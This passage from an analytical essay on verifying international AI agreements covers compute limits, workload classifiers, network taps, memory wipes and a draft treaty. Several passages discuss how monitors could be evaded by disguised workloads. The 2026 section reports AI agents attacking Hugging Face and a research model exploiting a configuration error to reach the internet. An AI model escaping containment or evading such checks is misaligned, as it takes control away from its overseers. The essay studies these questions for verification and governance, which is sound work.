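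A developer can also get better results from a model without changing its weights. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that performance improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning during inference. A cap on training compute would therefore restrict only one of the ways compute can improve performance.

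These overlaps create a legal problem as well as a technical one. An answer that a model writes for a customer is ordinary inference, but it becomes part of a training run if the developer later trains on it, even though the chips may have done exactly the same work. A rule that counted such answers towards a training limit would depend on what the developer did with them afterwards, much as the BWC depends on what a laboratory does with a culture. A rule that ignored them would be easier to check, but would leave out a growing part of how developers improve their models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concentrates on pre-training but acknowledges that future agreements may need to cover post-training or inference.

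### How quickly a cluster could convert

The time a state would need to carry out forbidden training on permitted chips resembles the breakout time in the Iran deal. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If 10,000 such chips ran at 50 per cent of that speed, together they would do 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second and pass 10^24 FLOP in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Sixteen chips would do 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second and need about four years.

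The time grows in proportion to the limit, so the same 10,000 chips would need 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 230 days to reach 10^26. A stricter limit therefore leaves other governments less time to notice that someone is breaking it. Newer chips are faster than the H100, which shortens all these times. Draft treaties propose various limits, and 10^24 is only a round number used here as an example.

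The figure of 2.3 days also assumes that the data and software are ready and that the chips have fast links to one another. A cluster built only to serve users might have slower links, and would then fall well short of 50 per cent in training. A data centre could hold 10,000 chips in 625 isolated groups of 16, each of which would need four years to pass the limit. If the operator could connect the groups efficiently, together they would need only 2.3 days.

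Iran's breakout time under its nuclear deal was nearly a year, but a violation on a cluster of this size could begin and end between monthly visits. Most proposals would therefore monitor the chips continuously or make the operator keep records that a verifier can check later.

An operator can disguise one workload as another, so checks have to withstand deliberate deception as well as honest confusion. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but warned that states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress. Tests published since have made some of the checks more credible, though most of the tests used only a few chips or a single type of workload.

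### Classifying workloads

Cloud providers already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could use such information to tell large-scale training from inference, and to estimate the compute consumed, without reading the customer's code or data. This is a sensible idea for domestic regulation, where the provider and the customer are often different companies and the provider has little reason to help a customer break the law. It is less useful for a treaty between rivals, because some of the largest AI developers, such as Google, run their own data centres, and a government that wanted to cheat could order a provider to help.

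Scher and Thiergart also doubted that a verifier could easily classify workloads from signs such as power use if a determined state was trying to deceive it. They thought it might be feasible if the verifier temporarily had access to the code, because it could then collect correctly labelled examples from the same machines.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tested the idea on real chips in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, which reveal only the physical effects of a computation, not the model or the data. Over five rounds, they alternated between improving a classifier that detects training and improving the attempts to fool it, using nine chip models and 20 families of evasion strategy. The classifier was right about whether a workload was training 98.2 per cent of the time over the whole collection, but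 its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent on the most difficult unfamiliar workloads when they were disguised.

Even the higher figure implies 18 mistakes in every 1,000 classifications. A flag could give a verifier reason to look more closely, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. The readings also come from the operator's own chips and software, which a rival government would have little reason to trust.

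Instruments outside the chip would help identify its workload. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes tests in which an external probe recorded 1,610 traces from 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including 680 traces of workloads meant to deceive. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* examined whether patterns in a single chip's power readings could distinguish language-model training from inference and from training other kinds of model.

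These laboratory tests are useful, but a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips. Classifying each chip separately does not show whether they are all working on the same model, which a verifier would need to know before comparing their total computation with a limit. In reinforcement learning, a classifier could also correctly label most of the chips as running inference without showing that the cluster as a whole is training a model.

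### Network taps and recomputation

A verifier could ask the operator to declare what the chips did and then repeat a sample of the work, rather than guess from outward signs. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from MIRI, describes such a system in detail. The system relies on network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it.

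Cankaya would put taps on the links that carry requests into a group of chips and answers out of it. The taps would send the verifier only a hash of the traffic, and the operator would keep the original data. A hash is a short string calculated from the data that changes unpredictably if the data changes, and nobody can realistically reconstruct the data from it.

Later, the verifier would choose some of the hashes at random. The operator would have to put the matching data, the model and the settings into a sealed computing facility inside its own data centre. Computers there would check that the data matched the hashes, run the model again on the same inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. Only a brief verdict would leave the facility, so the verifier would learn whether the chips had done what the operator claimed without seeing the customers' messages or the model's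 weights. This addresses the disclosure constraint that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

Rival governments would not trust each other's computers, so in Cankaya's design the operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer for the facility, and a result leaves only if the machines agree. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that both sides of an inspection could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his system, the two sides would need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a joint that splits the light in a glass fibre, which inspectors could examine under a microscope.

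#### How much a sample can show

Random checks can cover a great deal of work with little effort, because the number needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction p of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, the chance that n checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A verifier therefore has a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1 per cent of the records with 300 checks, or 0.1 per cent with 3,000.

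At the speed assumed in the conversion example, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours, or 0.63 per cent of the 87.6 million chip-hours that 10,000 chips provide in a year. If the operator recorded that time as inference, about 470 checks spread evenly over the year's chip-hours would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This is encouraging, but it assumes that the records cover all of the chips' activity and that recomputation exposes every false record.

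#### Mismatches and false alarms

Recomputation produces a new kind of ambiguity, because an honest operator's calculation may not come out exactly the same the second time. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya argues that the operator can make the results match by recording the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips processed together. He has demonstrated exact replay on a model with four billion weights, which is very small by current standards.

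Other mismatches could come from a faulty memory cell, a software bug or a lie. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, but cheating would become less risky if the operator could always blame a fault. An AI agreement could set a tolerance in advance, as the negotiators of the nuclear yield limit did, but only after extensive testing had shown how often mismatches occur when operators are honest. Cankaya leaves open how the parties would investigate a mismatch and who would judge the result.

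#### What engineers have built

Network taps are an established technology. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 networking devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt. Engineers have also built prototype taps for AI servers, and the hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system with taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The complete system, with rival computers in a sealed facility, exists only as a design.

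*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, also by Cankaya, lists unresolved questions about splitting the light signals on the very fast links that chips use for training, and recommends starting with a demonstration on chips used only for inference. Inference is easier to monitor because a few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so the taps only have to handle requests, answers and some administrative traffic. To monitor a permitted training run, the verifier would need either a much larger perimeter or taps that could handle gradients.

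Cryptographers are developing zero-knowledge proofs that would make the sealed facility unnecessary. With such a proof, the operator could convince the verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data it used. According to Cankaya, one system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. That is too slow to check every calculation, but the method might eventually be fast enough to check samples.

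*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal to tap every cable between a cluster and the outside world, which would give a verifier raw evidence of what the chips had done. The paper leaves to others the questions of which workloads an agreement should allow and whether declared workloads comply, and it does not cover chips that the operator never declared.

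### Limits on the links between servers

Training a large model requires far more traffic between chips than inference does, so a verifier could make large-scale training impractical on chips meant for inference. It could let chips communicate freely within a group but allow very little data to pass between groups. The chips could still serve users but would train a large model very slowly. Like the SALT II rule on tankers, this limit requires no judgement about the operator's intentions.

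Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. When they trained a model with eight billion weights across both, traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to causing a false alarm, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second, below the proposed limit of one megabyte per second. Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because the chips spent longer computing between transfers.

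The researchers also tried a published form of training that needs much less communication. It cut total traffic between the servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were still far above inference levels, and the monitor flagged them. This is good evidence that the check works against one obvious challenge. Further advances in low-communication training could narrow the gap, and the researchers regard this as the main threat to the method.

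The paper lists several other limitations. The four chips it tested were much less capable than a production cluster, and the operator controlled the software that took the measurements, so a rival government could not rely on it. Loading a model onto the chips before inference exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading. Most importantly, the difference in traffic between training and inference holds mainly for pre-training that updates all of a model's weights. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, and the paper leaves open whether link limits would prevent it.

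The strength of such a limit also depends on how long it takes to remove. An operator could lift a restriction in its own software in moments, but installing missing cables and switches would take much longer. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the AI verification company Lucid Computing, would put a separate device at the edge of each group of servers to restrict its traffic. Amodo has built a prototype that limits the traffic of individual server trays. These devices would need protection against tampering, but an inspector could find and examine them.

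Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a reasonable limit would slow training by a factor of roughly 100. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would then need about 230 days to pass 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.3. That would give other governments much more time, as Iran's cap on centrifuges did. A cluster of 100,000 chips slowed by the same factor would need only 23 days, so the agreement would need stricter limits, or other checks, for larger sites.

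### Memory wipes

A training run has to store its progress, mainly the partly trained weights. If a verifier could make a group of chips erase all their memory and could confirm the erasure, any hidden training run on them would lose its progress unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere.

In the proof described in Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, the verifier sends a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough further numbers to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers stored at randomly chosen places and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. Recalculating a missing number would take longer than that, so correct replies show that the machine stored the numbers and had almost no room for anything else.

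Amodo first tested memory wiping on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and erased more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory. It then measured how fast a server with H200 chips ran the calculations. From these results it estimated that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, a newer and larger Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes. Disks were much slower. The firm's one-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes to fill, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than a day. Amodo corrected its first published results because it had left out part of the security requirement.

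A daily 43-minute wipe would take about 3 per cent of an operator's computing time, a loss that a government wanting an agreement might accept. If the disks were wiped too, even a weekly wipe would take about a seventh of that time. Amodo is therefore looking at wiping disks in parallel and at keeping storage separate from the chips.

A wipe shows that the memory was practically empty at one moment, but not what the chips did before or afterwards, so it works best alongside a limit on the links between groups of chips. At the assumed speed, a group of 72 chips can do about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a day, less than a three-hundredth of a 10^24 FLOP training run. If the operator had to wipe each group daily and could not move the results out without a tap recording the transfer, no single group could do much of the run. If all 10,000 chips could train together, they could do more than 40 per cent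 of it between two daily wipes.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated wiping a whole data centre at once. The verifier would also have to deal with network switches and other devices with their own memory.

### Accounting for all declared compute

The checks described so far apply to particular chips or pieces of work. Scher and Thiergart explain how a verifier could use them to support a claim about a whole data centre, an approach they call compute accounting. The operator would keep a register of everything its chips did, and the verifier would test its accuracy. The operator would then try to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

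In the example with 10,000 chips, the operator would have to account for more than 99.3 per cent of the year's chip-hours to rule out a single training run of 10^24 FLOP. If 5 per cent were unexplained, there would be room for almost eight such runs. With 100,000 chips, the unexplained share would have to stay below about 0.06 per cent. A higher limit on training runs would allow more error in the records. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 63 per cent of the smaller cluster's annual capacity, and an operator keeping honest records would be unlikely to leave that much unexplained.

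Data centres have many innocent gaps. Chips break down or wait for data, and engineers run short experiments that they may not document well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that experiments take up a significant share of chip use and may look different from both ordinary training and ordinary inference. Some customers use AI chips for other purposes, such as weather simulation. An operator might be unable to explain 5 per cent of its chip-hours only because it had kept poor records, and a verifier could not tell this from the numbers alone.

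Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then comparing the estimate with the declared total. The verifier needs to know how much power an efficient version of each declared workload should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Cankaya proposes similarly comparing a simulation of the hardware with the number of tokens or gradients the hardware actually produced. Compute accounting is still mostly a design, although some components have been tested in laboratories.

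#### Chips nobody declared

Even perfect accounting would miss undeclared chips, just as cameras in Iran's declared workshops could not count centrifuges made elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could count existing chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This could begin immediately if governments granted access. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, because several such sites might be able to train a model together.

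Governments could also use methods that need no new technology. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. A large training project needs many skilled people, and one of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively ready for use but are unsure how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The methods would matter most for hidden sites, which would have no taps or power meters. At the assumed speed, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in 23 days.

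## Permitted AI research and forbidden frontier training

A verifier could know what a group of chips did and still not know whether an agreement allowed it. That depends on how the agreement defines forbidden training and how it treats research that makes training more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft published by MIRI in November 2025, contains detailed definitions. Scher and colleagues want governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. They think this could take decades, and that building it sooner could cause human extinction. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

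### The terms of the draft

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring. Under Article II, a training run is any computation that optimises a model's weights by a learning or search method, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The rules depend on how much compute the run uses:

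| Threshold | Rule above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100s | Time to reach it on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report the run and get approval | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 1.2 days |

These times are half those in the earlier examples because Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit.

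The draft's ban would rule out training that is now routine. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many developers have released their models' weights, which nobody can recall. The draft therefore lets people keep running old models but limits how much they can retrain them.

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first give the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the training site. The developer could use only methods on an AI Technique Whitelist, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The technical body could also grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and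 other work that its Director-General considers safe. Some runs under these carve-outs could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

Article V requires governments to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Anyone could still train a model on that many chips for a week at home or in a small laboratory without asking permission, but reaching the banned amount of training would take two years. According to the paper, authorities would probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily but struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100.

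Limits on compute would not stop progress by themselves, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- distributed training methods that would work outside monitored sites, or methods designed to evade the thresholds;
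- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would class each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Controlled activities could continue under monitoring. Governments could not fund, publish or teach Banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general cognitive abilities.

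#### Disputes, force and withdrawal

Under Article XI, a government can raise a concern about an ambiguous situation. The other government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The council can then order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council needs consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Either could certainly block a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at a day's notice. In another version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, a 15-member council approves such inspections by majority vote. That would avoid the deadlock, but the two governments might be less willing to join a body that could outvote them.

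Article XII lets a government act against anyone, including through cyber operations and military strikes, if it has credible evidence of forbidden work aimed at superintelligence. Under Article II, the parties presume that unauthorised development above the limits has this aim. An accuser therefore doesn't have to prove intent, which the BWC requires, but an honest error in counting FLOP could, on paper, help justify an attack. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and it must be a last resort except in emergencies. The council reviews each case only after the government has acted.

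The draft has the usual supreme-interests withdrawal clause, with 12 months' notice. During those months the departing government must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it can still face force after it leaves. A government that left because it suspected its rival of cheating would have to give up its own chips first, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so. The paper acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and mentions stronger options, such as switches with which each country could permanently shut off the other's chips.

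### Adding up training runs

The draft's limits apply to a training run, but it isn't always clear where one run ends and the next begins. Before a large run, developers often train many small models with different settings to find which settings work best. The draft's definition of a training run includes these "large-scale hyperparameter searches". A laboratory might train 200 trial models with 6 × 10^21 FLOP each. If each model counts as a separate run, all of them fall below 10^22 FLOP and the laboratory need not report anything, but if the whole search counts as one run, it used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and broke the ban.

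Repeated updates raise the same question. A company might retrain an old model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP every month to keep its knowledge current. Each update is below the limit on post-training, but a year of them adds up to more than 10^24 FLOP. The company and a foreign government could honestly disagree about whether these are 12 products or one long run with breaks. The articles contain no rule for adding up linked runs.

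The articles also don't match the commentary. Article IV bans "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP, but according to the commentary, the limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and post-trains it with 2 × 10^23. The total is below 10^24, so the training fits the apparent intention but violates Article IV. Negotiators could fix this with one sentence if they noticed it before someone made an accusation.

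Reinforcement learning is harder, because the parties would have to decide whether inference counts towards the limit. By the earlier rule of thumb (2 FLOP per weight to write a token, 6 to train on it), a model that writes ten answers and trains on one uses 26 FLOP for every 6 it uses in training. A run that uses 6 × 10^22 FLOP for training alone therefore uses 2.6 × 10^23 with inference included, well above the post-training limit. Including inference seems to fit the draft better, because the draft defines a run as the whole process that optimises the weights. But that definition gives little guidance if another model wrote the answers months earlier.

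The draft settles one possible dispute, over the precision of the arithmetic, by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer therefore couldn't halve its declared total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

### Safety research and narrow AI

Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, although the authors hope that people will use the halt to learn how to build superintelligence safely. The exceptions in Article IV mention safety evaluations but not research into better ways of training a model to behave well.

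Safety research can also make models more capable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists better reward models among the company's alignment techniques. A reward model scores outputs in reinforcement learning, and a better one can discourage unsafe behaviour. OpenAI also wants to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the intended task. But a model that cannot cheat on its programming exercises will probably learn more about programming. One government could correctly describe a new method for preventing reward hacking as safety research, while another could correctly call it a significant improvement in training.

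The whitelist could make new safety methods especially hard to test. A researcher could try a new method below 10^22 FLOP without permission, but could use only approved methods above that. To get it approved, its supporters would have to persuade both governments that it was harmless before anyone had tried it at a larger scale. The technical body could grant a carve-out, but the council members could veto it.

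Research on verification may look forbidden too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, for example, tested their link limits against a training method that needs little communication. Improving that method might fall under the restriction on distributed training, even if the researcher only wanted to build a better detector. Biodefence researchers face the same difficulty when they need a dangerous strain to test a vaccine.

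The boundary between narrow and general AI is also unclear. Suppose a company asks to train a self-driving system with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company trains it on a huge amount of video so that it can predict traffic, and on language so that it can read signs and understand passengers. The resulting system might also be able to write software or answer legal questions, even though the company needed neither ability. A government that approved the system as a car component could feel deceived even if the company never lied.

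Scientific applications are even more difficult. Article VIII permits research focused on "scientific discovery" as long as it does not advance general abilities, but a system that can form hypotheses and write analysis code for chemistry can probably do much of the same work for machine learning.

The draft agreement uses FLOP limits because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The carve-outs still require this prediction, because officials must decide that a system is safe before it exists. Article XIII allows the technical body to test models after training, which would catch some mistakes. The body would also have a Research Controls division to answer researchers' questions about which work is permitted, similar to the American officials who decide which nuclear information is secret. This seems better than leaving each government to interpret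 the text on its own, although both governments would need to trust the answers.

### AI agents that do AI research

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a code editor. When an agent does AI research, the chips it runs on are performing inference. A verifier could confirm that a data centre ran only an old, permitted model and did no training, even if that model was developing a more efficient training algorithm.

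Scher and colleagues wrote that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They thought that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive monitoring.

Evidence from a year later suggests that this point is closer. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and running time is a poor guide to how much useful work agents do. People had intervened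 in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output.

Article VIII would still require each government to prevent Banned research, whether people or AI agents did it. But the draft's methods for detecting such research rely heavily on people. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper describes this as feasible because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. If agents did most of the work, a secret project would need fewer people, leaving fewer to interview and fewer who might report it.

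Much of the work AI agents do would also be hard to classify. OpenAI's researchers often use them to fix problems in research software and to monitor experiments. Repairing a data centre's software is ordinary maintenance, but if the repair makes training 10 per cent faster, it also saves compute. To classify the agents' work, a verifier would have to read it, which would expose the company's most valuable secrets.

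### What the pauses of 2026 covered

In the summer of 2026, AI companies paused some of their own work, and their announcements show how much the wording of a pause matters. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then allowed work to resume case by case.

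On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning "on our latest models intended for deployment". It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. That run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*.

The announced pause was much narrower than a pause in training as the draft agreement defines it. The announcement did not mention pre-training, and the words "intended for deployment" describe a purpose, which a company can change. A model meant for internal use would have been outside the pause, even if the company later decided to sell it.

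Anthropic's pause also depended on a judgement about which reinforcement learning environments were higher-risk. According to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks. Other companies could have adopted the same wording and paused quite different environments.

On 7 August OpenAI imposed extra restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model line, after finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, while that for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of this compute, and that the total dropped by only about 2 per cent. A rule that restricts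 one class of model may therefore mostly move compute to other classes.

Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for the remaining Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test security and safety improvements. OpenAI could decide for itself which runs qualified. Under a treaty, a rival government would have seen chips doing reinforcement learning on a frontier model during a pause, and would have had to judge the company's explanation.

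On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported that month. The wording is ambiguous because "with tool-use" might apply to all three activities or only to inference. A pre-training run, which normally uses no tools, would have to stop only if the phrase applies to inference alone.

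The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI had ended that pause and restarted training on 1 October. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models 11 days after the pause began. It had used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems, and had fixed the weaknesses they found. The safety work that let OpenAI end the pause therefore included running agents with tools, an activity the pause covered. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, said they had not verified its fixes for the flaws they reported.

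### How a fixed threshold drifts

A FLOP threshold becomes weaker over time if algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP made t years from now would match a run of 10^24 × 3^t FLOP today. To keep the rules equally strict, the technical body would have to lower both the training ban and the cap on unmonitored chips by the same factor:

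| Years from now | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run | Ban needed to stay as strict | Chip cap needed to stay as strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

After three years, the largest legal training run would be equivalent to a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, says developers had trained only about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. It also says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs. By the fourth year, the cap would therefore have to fall to about the capacity of one ordinary PC, and governments would have to monitor people's homes or give up on the original standard. MIRI calls monitoring consumer computers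 morally undesirable.

The estimate is uncertain. If algorithms improved only twofold each year, the three-year figure would be 8 × 10^24, and at fourfold it would be 6.4 × 10^25. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. But these figures come from a period when companies freely invested in better algorithms. The research ban is meant to slow this progress, and nobody knows by how much.

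The draft lets the Director-General lower a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either government could therefore restore the old threshold by withholding approval, perhaps because it honestly doubted that algorithms had improved. The negotiators of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear yields did not have this problem, because a kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974.

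The technical body could measure progress by testing models from the monitored band, but the results might be ambiguous. If a new model performed far better than expected, its developer might have used forbidden research or might have cleaned its data more carefully. The draft counts data curation among the methods used to create frontier models, so a developer could break the rules through data cleaning it considered routine.

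### Objections and replies

Compute thresholds are often criticised because compute is a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues agree and would rather limit what models can do, but they point out that developers can at least estimate compute in advance. This is a good reason to use FLOP for large pre-training runs, but a weaker one where developers get better results from more inference. They concede that reasoning models are an early sign of this. They think their agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but might not if governments waited.

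A critic who shares the authors' fears might object that the draft leaves too many chips in place. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, well within the five-day deadline for answering a complaint. The authors considered eliminating existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They preferred to let people keep using current AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. They also set the ban below the level they consider dangerous, which leaves some margin. The same cluster would need about 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

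The ban on research is more controversial, and its proponents call such bans "normally a bad idea". They argue that if governments limited only compute, better algorithms would keep raising capabilities until dangerous training no longer needed a large data centre. A sudden discovery could also undermine the agreement with little warning, and some new approach to AI might need far fewer chips. This argument is quite strong if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for decades. Someone who wanted a pause of two or three years could accept more algorithmic progress and leave research unrestricted.

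The precedents cited for a research ban give it only limited support. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Whether this is constitutional remains unresolved, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. AI knowledge is also already widespread, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences.

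Critics also worry that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. One reply is that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence would hold far more power than any inspector. This will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but it is much less convincing to those who think it is distant or impossible, because they would be accepting surveillance to guard against a danger they doubt.

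Others think a short pause could be enough, because AI could soon do alignment research. OpenAI makes a similar case for building an automated researcher, which it hopes could also work on safety. Scher and colleagues respond that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might not be trustworthy. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that it cannot assume progress on safety will keep pace with capabilities.

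Even a government that supported a research ban would have trouble confirming that its rival was obeying it. The authors expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI undetected. They reasonably expect that most scientists would rather keep a legal job than join a forbidden project. That preference would slow companies and universities more than a secret state programme, which could pay its staff and tell them the work was legal.

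## How unclear evidence became accusation, and when it led to withdrawal

A government that suspects a rival of breaking an arms control agreement can keep quiet, raise the matter privately, accuse the rival in public, or withdraw from it. The disputes over radars, missiles, nuclear tests and biodefence give some idea of which it will choose when the evidence is unclear.

| Dispute | Kind of ambiguity | Accuser | Did the charge prove true? | What settled it | Did anyone leave over it? |
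|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | One object, two functions | United States | Yes | Soviet admission in 1989 | No |
| Thule and Fylingdales radars | Meaning of the rule on new radars | Soviet Union | Arguable, but the text favours the Soviet reading | Nothing | No |
| 9M729 missile | Range, and purpose of test flights | United States | Probably | Nothing | Yes, the United States in 2019 |
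| Mk-41 launchers in Romania | What a launcher could fire | Russia | Not on the treaty's text | Nothing | No, but Russia suspended the treaty after the American notice |
| Soviet test yields | Measurement near a limit | United States | Probably not | On-site measurement in 1988 | No |
| Tremors at Lop Nor in 2020 | Cause of a weak signal | United States | Unknown | Nothing so far | No |
| American germ projects revealed in 2001 | Purpose | Former officials and other critics | Arguable for one project of three | Nothing | No |
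| Laboratories in Ukraine | Purpose | Russia | No convincing evidence | Nothing | No |

Only the 9M729 missile led a government to leave a treaty. The Krasnoyarsk radar was the clearest violation, yet the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for more than twelve years after the Soviet admission. In 1988 the American delegation warned that the United States might have to declare the radar a material breach, but it never did.

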